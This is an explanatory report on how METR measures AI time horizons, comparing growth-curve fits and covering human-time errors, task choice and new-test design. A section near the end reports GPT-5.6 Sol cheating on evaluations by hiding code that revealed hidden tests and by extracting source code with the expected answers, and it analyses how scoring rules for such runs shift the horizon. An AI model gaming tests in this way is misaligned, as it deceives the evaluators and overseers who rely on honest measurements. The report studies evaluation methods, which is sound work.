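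METR's published figures may therefore be closer to a general ability score expressed in minutes than to the task length at which a system passes half its runs. Nguyen and Fithian say that if the relation between difficulty and human time really is curved, such figures shouldn't be called time horizons, though they may still be valuable measures of ability. The two interpretations give nearly the same numbers wherever f is close to a straight line, which on METR's suite is most of the range outside 2 to 30 minutes. Without much longer tasks, nobody can check whether the interpretations would still agree for systems that can do a week's work.

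## Fitting the trend over time

A success curve summarises many hundreds of runs by one AI system, while a trend over time has only one point per system, its horizon plotted against its release date. Analysts usually keep only the systems that set a new record. As Nguyen and Fithian note, release dates play no part in estimating the horizons, so the exponential growth on METR's chart is a pattern in the estimates and isn't built into the horizon formula. But a dozen or so uncertain points are compatible with many other curves.

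### An exponential and the start of an S-curve

An S-curve starts out like an exponential, then slows down and levels off at a ceiling. It rises fastest at its inflection point, where it has reached half the ceiling. If E is the exponential that the curve follows at the start and L is the ceiling, its height is

H = E / (1 + E/L)

This is the same as H = E × (1 − H/L), so the S-curve is below the exponential by a fraction H/L, the share of the ceiling it has reached. The gap is 1% when the curve is at 1% of the ceiling and 50% at the inflection point.

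The table shows an exponential that reaches one hour in year 0 and doubles every six months, along with two S-curves that start the same way.

| Year | Exponential | S-curve with a 1,000-hour ceiling | S-curve with a 100-hour ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 3.75 minutes | 3.75 minutes | 3.75 minutes |
| 0 | 60 minutes | 59.9 minutes | 59.4 minutes |
| 2 | 16 hours | 15.7 hours | 13.8 hours |
| 4 | 256 hours | 204 hours | 72 hours |
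| 6 | 4,096 hours | 804 hours | 98 hours |

At year 2, the lowest curve is 14% below the highest. METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.6, from 5 to 66 hours, is far wider than that gap, so measurements this imprecise couldn't distinguish the three curves. At year 6, the exponential is 42 times as high as the lower S-curve.

Early points on an S-curve determine its growth rate, but they determine its ceiling and inflection date only in combination. In the table, raising the ceiling tenfold and moving the inflection point 20 months later barely changes the curve in the early years. METR gives this as a reason for not fitting S-curves, since small differences in the data can lead to "wildly different asymptotes", and adds that it has seen no sign of a slowdown. However, an exponential is an S-curve with an infinite ceiling, so choosing one makes the fit stable only by assuming a ceiling that the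 data don't determine.

### Moss's four growth curves

METR first estimates a horizon for each system and then fits a straight line to the logarithms of the horizons. Moss does both steps in one model, where each system's ability follows a trend over time. Ability in this model is a rescaled logarithm of the horizon, so a straight line in ability means exponential growth in the horizon. Moss compared four shapes for the trend and calculated when the 50% horizon would reach one month and 125 years. The 125-year threshold comes from the AI Futures group's forecasts of an automated coder.

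| Shape of ability over time | Parameters | One-month horizon: mean date and 95% range | 125-year horizon: mean date and 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 2 | September 2028 (March 2028 to May 2029) | July 2032 (June 2031 to October 2033) |
| Quadratic | 3 | November 2027 (March 2027 to October 2028) | December 2029 (July 2028 to March 2032) |
| Power law | 3 | January 2028 (May 2027 to January 2029) | June 2030 (December 2028 to January 2033) |
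| Saturating | 4 | Almost never | Almost never |

The leave-one-out predictive scores of the four shapes differ by at most about 6 log units. That difference would be strong evidence if the results were independent, but METR's results are correlated. Sivula and colleagues' warning about models with similar predictions also applies.

Leave-one-out scores are a weak test of a trend. When the analyst removes one result, the same system's other results still indicate its ability, so the shape of the trend hardly affects the prediction unless the model forces every system to lie exactly on the trend. A better test would remove whole systems, preferably the most recent ones.

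The power law can grow faster or slower than an exponential, and the fitted version grows faster. Moss concludes that the data don't support slower growth. That conclusion holds for the period the data cover, but the saturating curve fits about as well and eventually levels off.

Each date range in the table assumes that its curve has the correct shape. It also treats METR's human times as exact, and Moss warns that this makes all the ranges too narrow. The mean date for a 125-year horizon differs by 31 months between the linear and quadratic curves. Using marginal instead of typical 80% horizons delays that date by 20 months on the linear curve and 10 months on the quadratic.

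Moss's main analysis used only data from Time Horizon 1.1. Kwa objected that METR has results going back to GPT-2 in 2019, and that some of the curves would probably fit the earlier trend badly. He guessed that the linear curve and a slightly accelerating power law would fit the whole period best. Moss then merged the old and new data and refitted all four curves. Their scores differed by at most about 3 points, so the longer record didn't distinguish between the curves either.

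The refit did reveal a problem with all four curves. Systems from before Claude 3.5 Sonnet put a kink in the trend that no single smooth curve follows well. Moss had considered a straight line with a break around the release of o1, OpenAI's first reasoning system, but didn't fit one because the computations are slow. He thinks it is probably better to leave out the early systems because of the kink. That is reasonable for a short-term forecast, but it discards the evidence that the trend can change abruptly, and none of the four curves allows for such a change.

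### The S-curve with an inflection point in June 2025

Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, argue that a slowdown fits METR's data as well as continued exponential growth does. They fitted an S-curve to the horizons of 15 record-setting systems, from GPT-2 in February 2019 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025. The curve's inflection point is 6 June 2025, which had already passed when they did the analysis. Kwa and colleagues had also tried an S-curve but placed the inflection point far in the future.

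Ge and colleagues then proposed a model with two components:

horizon = γ1 × base × (1 + γ2 × reasoning)

"Base" is the ability a system gets from its general training. "Reasoning" is the extra ability it gets from training to reason step by step, and is zero for systems without that training. In the main version, each component follows its own S-curve over time, with fitted inflection points at 21 November 2024 for base ability and 6 June 2026 for reasoning. On this account, reasoning kept the horizons growing after progress in base ability slowed, and they will stop growing unless there is another breakthrough.

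They support the idea with a theorem about a simplified model, in which capability is the product of several S-curves with evenly spaced inflection points. The product grows quickly until the last inflection point and then levels off. But its percentage growth rate can only fall, because each component adds less to it over time. METR's horizons have grown faster since 2024, so the simplified model can't describe them. The fitted model can produce this speed-up, because its factor for reasoning starts at 1 and rises later.

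The next table gives Ge and colleagues' mean squared errors. These appear to be in squared minutes, so their square roots are typical errors in minutes.

| Curve | Mean squared error | Square root | What the fitting procedure optimised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single S-curve | 27 | 5 minutes | Squared errors in the horizon |
| Two components, S-curves | 204 | 14 minutes | Likelihood of the passes and failures |
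| METR's exponential | 340 | 18 minutes | Squared errors in the logarithm of the horizon |
| Two components, flexible splines | 512 | 23 minutes | Likelihood of the passes and failures |
| Two components, exponentials | 2,875 | 54 minutes | Likelihood of the passes and failures |

The last row shows that these errors are a poor guide to the shape of growth. If γ2 is close to zero, the model with two exponentials reduces to a single exponential like METR's, so it should be able to fit at least as well, yet its error is eight times as large. The difference must come from the fitting procedures, which optimised different quantities. The single S-curve had an advantage because its fit minimised the same error that the table reports.

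Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is unfair for this reason. They also point out that their models have more parameters than METR's and that they scored every curve on the data used to fit it. They present the plateau as a plausible alternative and say continued exponential growth is plausible too.

### Errors in minutes and errors in doublings

Measuring errors in minutes rather than on a logarithmic scale can reverse the ranking of two curves. Suppose an early system has a horizon of 1 minute and a later one 100 minutes.

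| | Early system | Later system | Sum of squared errors in minutes | Sum of squared errors in doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measured horizon | 1 minute | 100 minutes | | |
| Curve A | 1 minute | 80 minutes | 400 | 0.1 |
| Curve B | 10 minutes | 100 minutes | 81 | 11 |

Curve B is wrong by a factor of ten for the early system, which is only nine minutes. Curve A is wrong by 20 minutes for the later system, which is only a third of a doubling. B's squared error is therefore a fifth of A's when measured in minutes, but over a hundred times as large when measured in doublings.

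Least squares is equivalent to maximum likelihood when the errors are normal and have the same spread for every point. Fitting the horizons in minutes therefore assumes that METR knows GPT-2's horizon of a few seconds and GPT-5's horizon of over two hours to within the same number of minutes. METR's intervals are much wider in minutes for systems with long horizons, so the assumption of equal spread is closer to true on a logarithmic scale.

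A fit in minutes also gives the older systems little weight. GPT-4's horizon is about 4 minutes, and a curve that put it at 9 would add only 25 to the sum of squares, while a 20% error for GPT-5 would add about 750. A curve fitted this way to seven years of data mostly reflects the last year or two, and over so short a period a few points in a row can easily look like the middle of an S-curve. This may partly explain why Ge and colleagues found a much earlier inflection point than Kwa and colleagues, although Ge and colleagues also had newer data.

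The logarithmic scale can give the oldest systems too much weight. If GPT-2's horizon could be half a second or three seconds, the estimate is uncertain by more than two and a half doublings, yet an ordinary fit gives it the same weight as any other system's. Weighting each system by the precision of its estimate on the logarithmic scale would reduce both problems.

### A forum dispute over a singularity

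The same mistake led to a more dramatic claim. *Hyperbolic trend with upcoming singularity fits METR capabilities estimates*, a forum post written soon after METR measured GPT-5, fitted a curve on which the horizon becomes infinite at a date c:

H = A / (c − t)^q

The exponent q controls how the curve approaches that date. With q = 1, the mean squared error was a third of the exponential's, and higher values of q reduced it further. The post concluded that if growth was hyperbolic, the singularity would come very soon.

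A commenter, gjm, found that the author had fitted the hyperbola to the horizons but the exponential to their logarithms, then compared the two curves' errors on the original scale. When gjm fitted both curves on the original scale, the exponential had a total error of 0.107 and the hyperbola with q = 2 had 0.141. The exponential also fitted better when gjm fitted both to the logarithms. The author agreed and added a correction at the top of the post.

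Even a correct comparison would not have determined the date. The post gives the best singularity date for each exponent.

| Exponent q | Singularity date |
|---|---|
| 1 | 6 November 2025 |
| 2 | 6 May 2026 |
| 3 | 15 November 2026 |
| 4 | 29 May 2027 |
| 5 | 11 December 2027 |

After the first step, each increase of one in q makes the fitted date about 195 days later. This happens because the data mainly fix the growth rate, which for a hyperbola is q/(c − t), and a higher q with a later date c gives nearly the same rate. One unit of q per 195 days corresponds to a rate of about 1.87 a year, close to the 1.84 of gjm's exponential. As q increases without limit, the hyperbola approaches an exponential and the date of the singularity goes to infinity.

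The author limited q to 3, partly because exponents in physics are usually close to 1 and partly because of an argument that a singularity should follow within a few months of the horizon reaching one month. These assumptions, more than METR's data, kept the predicted singularity close.

The first three dates have now passed. Newsroom America, summarising a report in MIT Technology Review, says that METR's update of 20 November 2026 showed continued exponential progress on some tasks. AI systems were still weaker at tasks that require judgement, and METR's staff did not find any of the evaluations designed by the systems useful. This evidence counts against those three curves, but a hyperbola with a higher exponent could still be consistent with it.

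*Think Fast* (2026) made a similar comparison with horizons for AI systems that answer without writing out their reasoning. An exponential trend had an R² of 0.87, compared with 0.82 for a hyperbola and 0.46 for a straight line. The hyperbola's singularity date also changed a lot when the researchers refitted the curve to resampled data. They preferred the exponential partly because its refits were stable and a doubling time is easy to report. These are sensible reasons for choosing a summary, but they aren't evidence that growth will stay exponential.

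### The S-curve against later measurements

Ge and colleagues do not state the single S-curve's ceiling in their text, but their other results imply an upper limit. A mean squared error of 27.37 over 15 systems gives a total squared error of about 411, so the curve misses no system by more than about 20 minutes. METR's estimate for GPT-5 on the original task suite was 2 hours 17 minutes. The curve must therefore have been below about 2 hours 37 minutes when OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, and lower still at its inflection point in June. The ceiling is twice the height at the inflection point, so it must be less than about five and a quarter hours.

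Ge and colleagues' preprint is dated 9 February 2026. Five days earlier, METR had added GPT-5.2 to its chart, with a horizon of about six hours. Eleven days after the preprint, it added Claude Opus 4.6, with a horizon of about 12 hours. Scott Alexander's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* uses the S-curve as its leading example of forecasters expecting a trend to flatten just when they happen to be studying it.

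The new estimates come from the larger task suite, which raised GPT-5's estimated horizon to about three hours. Scaling the ceiling by the same factor gives just under seven hours. The best estimate for Opus 4.6 is well above that, but its interval starts at 5 hours, and Barry's rough correction for errors in human times lowers the estimate to 7 hours 38 minutes. Lee reports that David Rein of METR has also stressed how noisy the measurement is. The Opus 4.6 result alone is therefore only moderate evidence against the curve.

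An early version of Claude Mythos Preview provides stronger evidence. METR added it on 8 May 2026 with an estimated horizon of at least 16 hours and a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable on its current suite. *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it* describes the result as the upper edge of what METR could measure. The notice mainly concerns how far above 16 hours the horizon is. A horizon under seven hours would be hard to reconcile with the result, so this S-curve has almost certainly failed. S-curves with much higher ceilings fit as well as before.

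The published version, for the machine-learning conference ICML, makes the claim just as strongly. The preprint's title was a question, but the title is now *Position: AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*. The abstract still places the inflection point in the past, without giving a new date or ceiling, and also calls for more rigorous ways to evaluate AI forecasts.

The model with two components is harder to test because its forecast stays close to METR's exponential until about 3 July 2026 and only then starts to level off. METR's suite reached its limit in May, two months before the forecasts separated. The November update by Kinniment and colleagues includes much longer tasks, and the continued exponential progress it reports is evidence against a plateau. But Nguyen and Fithian warn that there is no reason to expect difficulty to rise with human time at the same rate among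 new, longer tasks. A change of suite could therefore create a bend in the trend or hide one.

Leaving out unreliable measurements can also affect the shape of the fitted trend. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) fits straight lines to the logarithms of METR's horizons and, following METR's rule, omits systems with horizons above 16 hours. A system whose true horizon is exactly 16 hours enters the fit only if its estimate is too low. If progress speeds up, the rule removes the systems that would show the change most clearly. A fit could instead treat each omitted system as having a horizon of at least 16 hours, which uses the information without relying on an exact value.

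The paper also describes a plan to fit the trend to systems released before a chosen date and compare its predictions with later measurements. According to the paper, success would show how well the earlier trend predicted those measurements, but couldn't confirm that its predictions about the future are correct.

Alexander suggests that people who don't trust any model of AI progress should, by default, expect a trend to last about as long again as it has lasted so far. In 2026, dating the trend from 2019 gives a median of about seven more years and a 22% chance that it ends within two. But if the trend last changed in 2024, with the first reasoning systems, the median is only two more years. The rule also doesn't predict whether the next change would be a slowdown or a speed-up.

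### Epoch AI's test for acceleration

METR's original 2025 report suggested that horizons might have started doubling every three to five months instead of every seven. *METR Time Horizons* points out that only six data points supported this. Later estimates of about four months agree with it, but at the time a few unusually good systems could have produced the same pattern.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested for a speed-up using four measures of capability from several points in time:

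- the Epoch Capabilities Index
- the logarithm of METR's 50% horizon
- an index built from several mathematics benchmarks
- an index built from WeirdML V2, a benchmark of unusual machine-learning problems

It compared eight curves on each. One was a single straight line, another had separate straight lines for reasoning and non-reasoning systems, and a third was a straight line that could include a break if this improved the BIC. The other five accelerate smoothly: a line with a logarithmic term, a quadratic, a power law, an exponential and a hyperbola. The horizons are already logarithms, so the exponential means double-exponential growth in hours.

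Epoch AI fitted every curve by least squares on the same scale, which avoids the mistake in the hyperbolic post. It also tested how well the curves predicted later data. For METR's horizons, it fitted systems released up to January 2024, predicted the later ones, then added the next system to the fitting data and repeated the process. Its main score was the typical error over the following six months. Leave-one-out scoring predicts earlier systems by also using later ones, but this test uses only earlier systems, as a forecaster must.

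Separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning systems did best on the first three measures. Reasoning systems showed a one-off jump and then improved roughly two to three times as fast as the others. The conclusion held under four ways of selecting and interpolating the data. Epoch AI tested which other curves were close by removing one observation at a time (or, for daily data, a block of 10%) and checking whether another curve overtook the best one. Several accelerating curves also did well, so the test supports a speed-up but doesn't determine its exact form or rate.

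On WeirdML V2, a single straight line did best. The benchmark gives systems only five attempts to submit working code, without outside tools, and developers haven't concentrated their recent training on that setting. But the data cover only about a year before reasoning models appeared, so the test might have missed a change in the trend.

The agreement between the other three measures is weaker evidence than it appears. The Epoch index now includes METR's horizons, and all three measures concentrate on programming and mathematics. Epoch AI points out that developers can check answers automatically in these fields, which makes it easier to train systems in them. The analysts also knew in 2026 that reasoning systems had been important, which a forecaster in early 2024 would not have known.

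Epoch AI restricted the parameters of all five smooth curves to acceleration, so none of them can slow down. Only the two curves with separate or broken lines could have shown a lower growth rate in recent data. The test therefore addresses whether progress sped up, but it doesn't compare acceleration with an S-curve like Ge and colleagues'.

### A step or a steeper slope

After an apparent speed-up, analysts also have to distinguish a one-off improvement from a lasting change in the growth rate. Suppose an index has been rising by 10 points a year, and six months after a possible change, a new system scores 5 points above the old trend. A single step of 5 points would explain this, and so would a doubling of the growth rate to 20 points a year. A year after the change, new systems would still be 5 points above the old trend if there was a single step, but 10 points above it if the growth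 rate had doubled.

This problem affects the most recent evidence of acceleration. In November 2026, METR published an 11-week investigation of AI research at Anthropic. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8).

*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, an essay on the report (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement), says that the public systems alone could also fit a single step at Claude Mythos, with no other change in the growth rate. It argues that several newer, unreleased systems rule this out because they continue along the steeper line. Points spread over a longer period can help distinguish a step from a change in slope, but outsiders can't run these systems to check their scores.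 The ratio of 1.9 also depends on equal increases on the index being equal gains in capability, and *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* disputes that any such scale exists.

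## Varying the data and scoring decisions as well as the formula

Two analysts can fit the same formula to the same runs and still report different time horizons, because they may make different decisions about how long each task takes people, which tasks to include and whether a doubtful run counts as a pass. Comparing curves doesn't reveal the effect of these decisions, because every curve is fitted to the same table of results.

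Suppose the length of the four-hour tasks in the running example is an expert's estimate. The few people who finished such tasks took about two hours, but most people gave up, so neither figure is clearly better. Suppose also that two of the system's four passes on these tasks used a loophole that some reviewers would allow and others wouldn't. With two human times, two scoring rules and two formulas, the evaluator can run eight analyses.

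| Longest tasks take | Two doubtful runs | 50% horizon, logistic | 50% horizon, Weibull | 99% horizon, logistic | 99% horizon, Weibull | Weibull shape |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 hours | Pass | 60 minutes | 68 minutes | 36 seconds | 9 seconds | 0.69 |
| 4 hours | Fail | 51 minutes | 59 minutes | 80 seconds | 24 seconds | 0.85 |
| 2 hours | Pass | 49 minutes | 53 minutes | 82 seconds | 41 seconds | 0.97 |
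| 2 hours | Fail | 44 minutes | 49 minutes | 131 seconds | 78 seconds | 1.17 |

The 50% horizon stays between 44 and 68 minutes. The 99% horizon varies much more, and the data matter more than the formula. Changing the formula while keeping the same data changes it about fourfold at most, but changing the data while keeping the Weibull curve changes it about ninefold. Even the explanation can reverse. A shape of 0.69 means that the hazard rate falls as tasks get longer, and a shape of 1.17 means that it rises. (Sixty runs are too few to exclude a constant rate in any of the four versions.)

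### Multiverse analysis

*Increasing Transparency Through a Multiverse Analysis* (Steegen, Tuerlinckx and colleagues, 2016) proposed running the analysis with every reasonable combination of such choices and reporting all the results. Steegen and colleagues tried this on two psychology studies by Kristina Durante and colleagues, who had reported that the link between fertility and religiosity differs between single women and women in relationships. Durante's team had to decide, for example, which days of the menstrual cycle to count as fertile. Where possible, Steegen and colleagues took their alternatives from other papers by Durante's team.

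The first study had 120 usable combinations. The published analysis had a p-value of 0.012, but only 7 of them gave a p-value below 0.05. In the second study, 88 of 210 combinations did. Much of the variation came from one ambiguous answer on the questionnaire, "dating or involved with only one partner", which could describe a single woman or a woman in a relationship. A clearer question would have reduced the 120 combinations to 40.

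Steegen and colleagues varied only the choices made in preparing the data, but suggested combining each one with different statistical models, as in the table above. Testing the combinations matters because the effect of one choice may depend on the other.

An analyst also has to exclude combinations that make no sense. *Multicurious*, a guide to the method (Short, Breznau and colleagues, 2026), suggests asking whether a researcher could defend the analysis to reviewers if it were the only one. It applies this test to whole combinations, since two reasonable choices can be unreasonable together. Steegen and colleagues started with 180 combinations for the first study and dropped 60 that used one measure of cycle length to exclude women and another to work out when they were fertile. In METR's data, an analyst could reasonably cap the longest human times or statistically correct all the human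 times for errors, but doing both would partly correct the same error twice. METR's old penalty on steep slopes was a mistake, so no combination should include it.

The remaining analyses should also estimate the same quantity. An analysis of typical 80% horizons and one of marginal 80% horizons may both be defensible, but the difference between their results doesn't measure the uncertainty in either. In *What's a multiverse good for anyway?*, Rohrer, Hullman and Gelman describe a project in which many teams analysed the same data and got widely varying results. A later reanalysis kept only the analyses that plausibly addressed the same question, and the variation shrank considerably.

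Del Giudice and Gangestad (2021), in *A Traveler's Guide to the Multiverse*, consider five decisions with two options each, which produce 32 combinations. If one option is better for each decision, only one combination (3%) has the better option for all five. An average over the 32 would then mostly reflect bad analyses.

Even with a well-chosen set of analyses, the share that give a result isn't the probability that the result is true. Three of the eight invented analyses put the 50% horizon below 50 minutes. Suppose the evaluator lists the two-hour figure twice, once as the median of the human times and once as their practically equal geometric mean. Six of her 12 analyses now put the horizon below 50 minutes, so the share has risen from three eighths to a half, although she has learned nothing about the system.

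Short and colleagues therefore recommend treating each result as possible, however often it occurs. Agreement between analyses can also mislead, because many of them use nearly identical data. The range leaves out the sampling error in each of the eight horizons, so it is not a confidence interval.

Rohrer and colleagues warn against using the method to settle disputes, because analysts who disagree about the question will also disagree about what to include. They cite two teams that applied it to the same data on teenagers' well-being and use of digital technology. One concluded that any association was small. The other disputed some of the choices, looked specifically at girls and social media, and found a substantial association. The method is more useful for finding which decisions matter, and METR's data provide several examples.

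### Errors in human times

Barry's error ranges for human times, which cover 80% of cases, are a factor of about three for single timings and four for expert estimates. He got the first by comparing people's successful attempts at the same task, and the second by comparing estimates with later timings. If the errors are independent, taking the geometric mean of four timings should narrow the range to a factor of about 1.6, but most of METR's longest tasks have only an estimate.

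These errors flatten the success curve. Suppose a system follows the standard curve with h = 60 minutes and b = 1, and that half the tasks recorded as 15 minutes really take 5 minutes and the other half take 45. The system passes 92% of the first group and 57% of the second, so its success rate on tasks recorded as 15 minutes is 75% instead of 80%. If tasks recorded as 4 hours are off by the same factor of three, its success rate on them is 25% instead of 20%. At one hour, the errors cancel out and the rate stays at 50%. A curve fitted to these rates has a slope of about 0.8 instead of 1, and an 80% horizon of about 10 minutes instead of 15.

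In this example the 50% horizon doesn't change, because the results are balanced around it. But for a system near the top of METR's task range, the flatter curve reaches 50% at a longer task length. The longest recorded times are also more likely to be too long than too short, because the most extreme values in any noisy set of measurements tend to be exaggerated. This lengthens the horizons of strong systems further.

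Barry's correction, which adds errors of increasing size and extrapolates the trend back to zero, is a method called SIMEX, short for "simulate and extrapolate". If λ is the variance of the added errors as a multiple of the variance already present, he assumed that the horizon follows

horizon with added errors = observed horizon × e^(βλ)

The refits determine β. Setting λ to −1 then gives an estimate of the horizon without any errors.

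For Claude Opus 4.6, the corrected 50% horizon is 7 hours 38 minutes, 36% below the original. That corresponds to a β of about 0.45, so doubling the error variance would lengthen the horizon by about 57% on average. However, all the simulations have λ at zero or above, and the corrected horizon depends on how the horizon behaves below zero. A straight line through the fitted values at λ = 0 and λ = 1 would give about 5 hours 10 minutes instead. Barry says the true reduction for leading systems could be anywhere from nothing to 60%.

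Other errors in human times push the horizon in the opposite direction. METR averages only successful attempts, which leaves out people who gave up or ran out of time and might have needed much longer. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, finds that accounting for failed attempts raises horizons by 28% to 47%. The post also finds that including the uncertainty in human times widens the confidence intervals by 14%. A systematic error as large as the typical spread between people would raise or lower horizons by a factor of 2.3.

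Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation that ErnestScribbler tried. That supports the earlier argument that an error affecting all tasks equally doesn't change the trend. But METR may have used more skilled people on harder tasks, in which case the error would grow with task length and could change the doubling time. ErnestScribbler couldn't test this and asked METR for the data. The analysis is a forum post, and AI wrote nearly all of its code, so the figures need checking.

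### Capping long tasks and dropping public ones

A cruder way to deal with exaggerated human times is to cap them. Barry recorded every task longer than 8 hours as an 8-hour task, because he was fairly confident that several tasks really take at least that long. The cap shortened the 50% horizons of recent systems by 10% to 15%, and had less effect on older systems and on 80% horizons.

Shorter task lengths would shorten the horizons even if the original times were right, so the reduction doesn't show that they were wrong. Barry is somewhat reassured that a few horizons remained above 8 hours, which suggests that wildly exaggerated times aren't responsible for them. But after capping, no task is longer than 8 hours, so the formula alone determines how far beyond 8 hours these horizons lie.

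Barry also tested how the choice of tasks affects the results. About 15% of METR's tasks are public, and an AI developer could have trained a system on them, deliberately or not. For most systems, leaving these tasks out changed the 50% horizon by only 5% to 10%, in either direction. For Claude Opus 4.6, the horizon fell by 40%, from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes.

Nearly all of that drop came from RE-Bench, a benchmark of machine-learning research tasks. METR's suite includes five of these tasks, all public. Claude Opus 4.5 had already mastered one, and Opus 4.6 did far better than Opus 4.5 on the other four.

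| RE-Bench task | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Training a small chat system by reinforcement learning | 0% | 100% |
| Solving programming-contest problems in Rust | 25% | 100% |
| Small scaling-law experiment | 25% | 86% |
| Repairing an embedding | 50% | 100% |

Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and METR found no sign in simple checks that Opus 4.6 had memorised them. The tasks mostly involve optimising something, which Opus 4.6 also does well elsewhere. Barry therefore thinks the scores are genuine and that the drop shows how much a few tasks can affect a horizon.

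If he is right, leaving out the public tasks removes real evidence about a skill the system has. If the system had seen the tasks in training, keeping them would overstate what it can do on new ones. The two versions of the suite also contain different mixes of work, so part of the gap comes from measuring different things, not from an error in either horizon. For example, a system that is unusually good at optimisation has a longer horizon on a suite with more optimisation tasks.

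Some decisions mattered much less. Leaving out the very short tasks, or giving every task equal weight instead of METR's square-root weighting, changed the horizons by less than 10%.

### Rival curves after the correction

Barry combined the correction for errors with the choice of tasks and several formulas. For Opus 4.6 under the standard curve, using only private tasks and correcting the human times gives a 50% horizon of 5 hours 20 minutes. If the two changes were independent, multiplying their separate effects would give about 4 hours 35 minutes. The effects therefore partly overlap, which varying one decision at a time would not have shown.

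The correction brought the four curves compared earlier to within 15% of each other on the full suite, and it also brings them closer together on the private tasks. Before the correction, METR's figures for the private tasks imply 50% horizons of about 5.8 hours with a common slope and 7.0 to 7.5 hours with the other three curves. After it, all four horizons are between 5.15 and 5.6 hours.

The private-task results support the earlier suggestion that the curves disagreed partly because the same errors affect them differently. A slope shared by all systems can't flatten to fit one system's results, and the correction changed the common-slope horizon by only 6% on the full suite and 3% on the private tasks.

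This evidence comes from one system, and Barry made the same assumptions about the errors for every curve. He calculated only point estimates, and the method failed for a locally fitted curve that sometimes never fell to 50%. Still, more accurate human times would probably reduce the disagreement about this horizon more than another formula would.

All these values lie within METR's original interval for Opus 4.6 of 5 to 66 hours.

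### GPT-5.6 Sol and cheating

In June, METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and got three very different estimates from the same runs. The system often cheated, which METR defines as exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a strategy that the task forbids. In one task, it hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed the hidden tests, and in another, it extracted source code containing the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public system it had tested with the same agent software.

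| Treatment of cheating runs | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Failure (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR considered none of these numbers robust. It believed that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of other leading systems, based on other benchmark scores and the long-term trend.

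Discarding the cheating runs left METR with no data on several long tasks that would have helped to locate the 50% point. It also treats the remaining runs as representative. If a system cheats mainly when it can't find an honest solution, discarding those runs removes many of its likely failures and makes it look more capable.

A small calculation shows why the answers differ so much. The stronger invented system passed all 20 runs at 15 minutes, 19 of 20 at one hour and 18 of 20 at four hours. Suppose that it cheated in six of its four-hour passes. Its 50% horizon stays at 37 hours if those six count as successes, but falls to about 18 hours if they are discarded (12 passes in 14 runs) and to about 5 hours if they count as failures (12 in 20). Only six of the 60 results change, but they are all on the longest tasks, which most influence the slope.

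The logistic curve matches the observed rates to within two percentage points in all three versions, so fit is no reason to prefer one of them. Held-out scores can't be used to choose between them either, because such scores compare predictions of the same results, and here the analysts disagree about what the results are. Changing the scoring rule until the curve fits best would only select the rule that suits the formula.

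The three rules also measure different things. If cheating counts as failure, the horizon reflects how often the system completes tasks within the rules, which depends on its tendency to cheat as well as its ability. If cheating counts as success, the horizon reflects how often the system gets the scoring program to accept its work by any means. That could be the right measure for someone worried about a system defeating its safeguards, but not for an employer who needs working software.

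Neither rule measures how well the system would have done if it hadn't been able to cheat. Each cheating run replaced an honest attempt that might have passed or failed, and the run's record doesn't show which. Counting all the missing attempts as failures or all as successes gives rough limits, which for GPT-5.6 Sol are 11 hours and more than 270 hours.

Even detecting cheating requires judgement. METR flags suspicious runs using AI systems, keyword searches and manual checks, and several people review the flagged runs before METR changes a score. METR believes that the prompts and the exact wording of a task can affect how often a system cheats. Two evaluators who agree on the scoring rule could therefore produce different tables, because they classify the same run differently or because their instructions change how the system behaves.

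## Choosing new tests that would separate the rivals

An evaluator who can't choose between rival formulas can run new tests at task lengths where the formulas make different predictions. She plots each formula's predicted success rate against the time humans take to complete a task and finds where the predictions differ most relative to sampling noise. Then she calculates how many independent tasks she needs at that length and checks whether anyone can build them.

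### How many tasks it takes

Suppose she tests one curve against one rival at a single task length. If the curve predicts a failure rate of f0 and the rival predicts f1, she needs approximately this many independent tasks:

n = ((1.96 × √(f0(1 − f0)) + 0.84 × √(f1(1 − f1))) / (f1 − f0))²

With that many tasks, she has a 5% chance of rejecting the curve if it is right and an 80% chance of rejecting it if the rival is right.

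The table applies this to three curves from the running example: the logistic curve with h = 60 minutes and b = 1, the Weibull curve with h = 60 minutes and k = 0.6, and the exponential curve with h = 78 minutes. The formula is unreliable where a curve predicts almost no successes, so the last two numbers in the final column come from exact probabilities.

| Human time | Success, logistic | Success, Weibull | Success, exponential | Tasks to separate logistic and Weibull | Tasks to separate logistic and exponential |
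|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 98.4% | 94.2% | 99.1% | 120 | 1,900 |
| 15 minutes | 80% | 74% | 88% | 360 | 200 |
| 4 hours | 20% | 20% | 12% | Over 100,000 | 170 |
| 8 hours | 11% | 9% | 1.4% | 1,600 | 40 |
| 16 hours | 6% | 2.6% | 0.02% | 320 | 50 |

In 120 one-minute tasks, the logistic curve predicts about two failures and the Weibull curve about seven. The evaluator can reject the logistic curve if she sees five or more failures. That would happen 5% of the time if the logistic curve were right and 83% of the time if the Weibull curve were right. The same tasks are a poor test of the logistic curve against the exponential, because both predict very few failures.

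Long tasks separate the logistic and exponential curves much better. In 50 tasks of 16 hours each, the logistic curve predicts about three successes and the exponential almost certainly none. If the logistic curve were right, the system would fail all 50 only about 5% of the time, so 50 independent failures would be evidence against it. They would be only weak evidence against the Weibull curve, which gives that result a 27% chance. The best test therefore depends on which two rivals the evaluator wants to separate.

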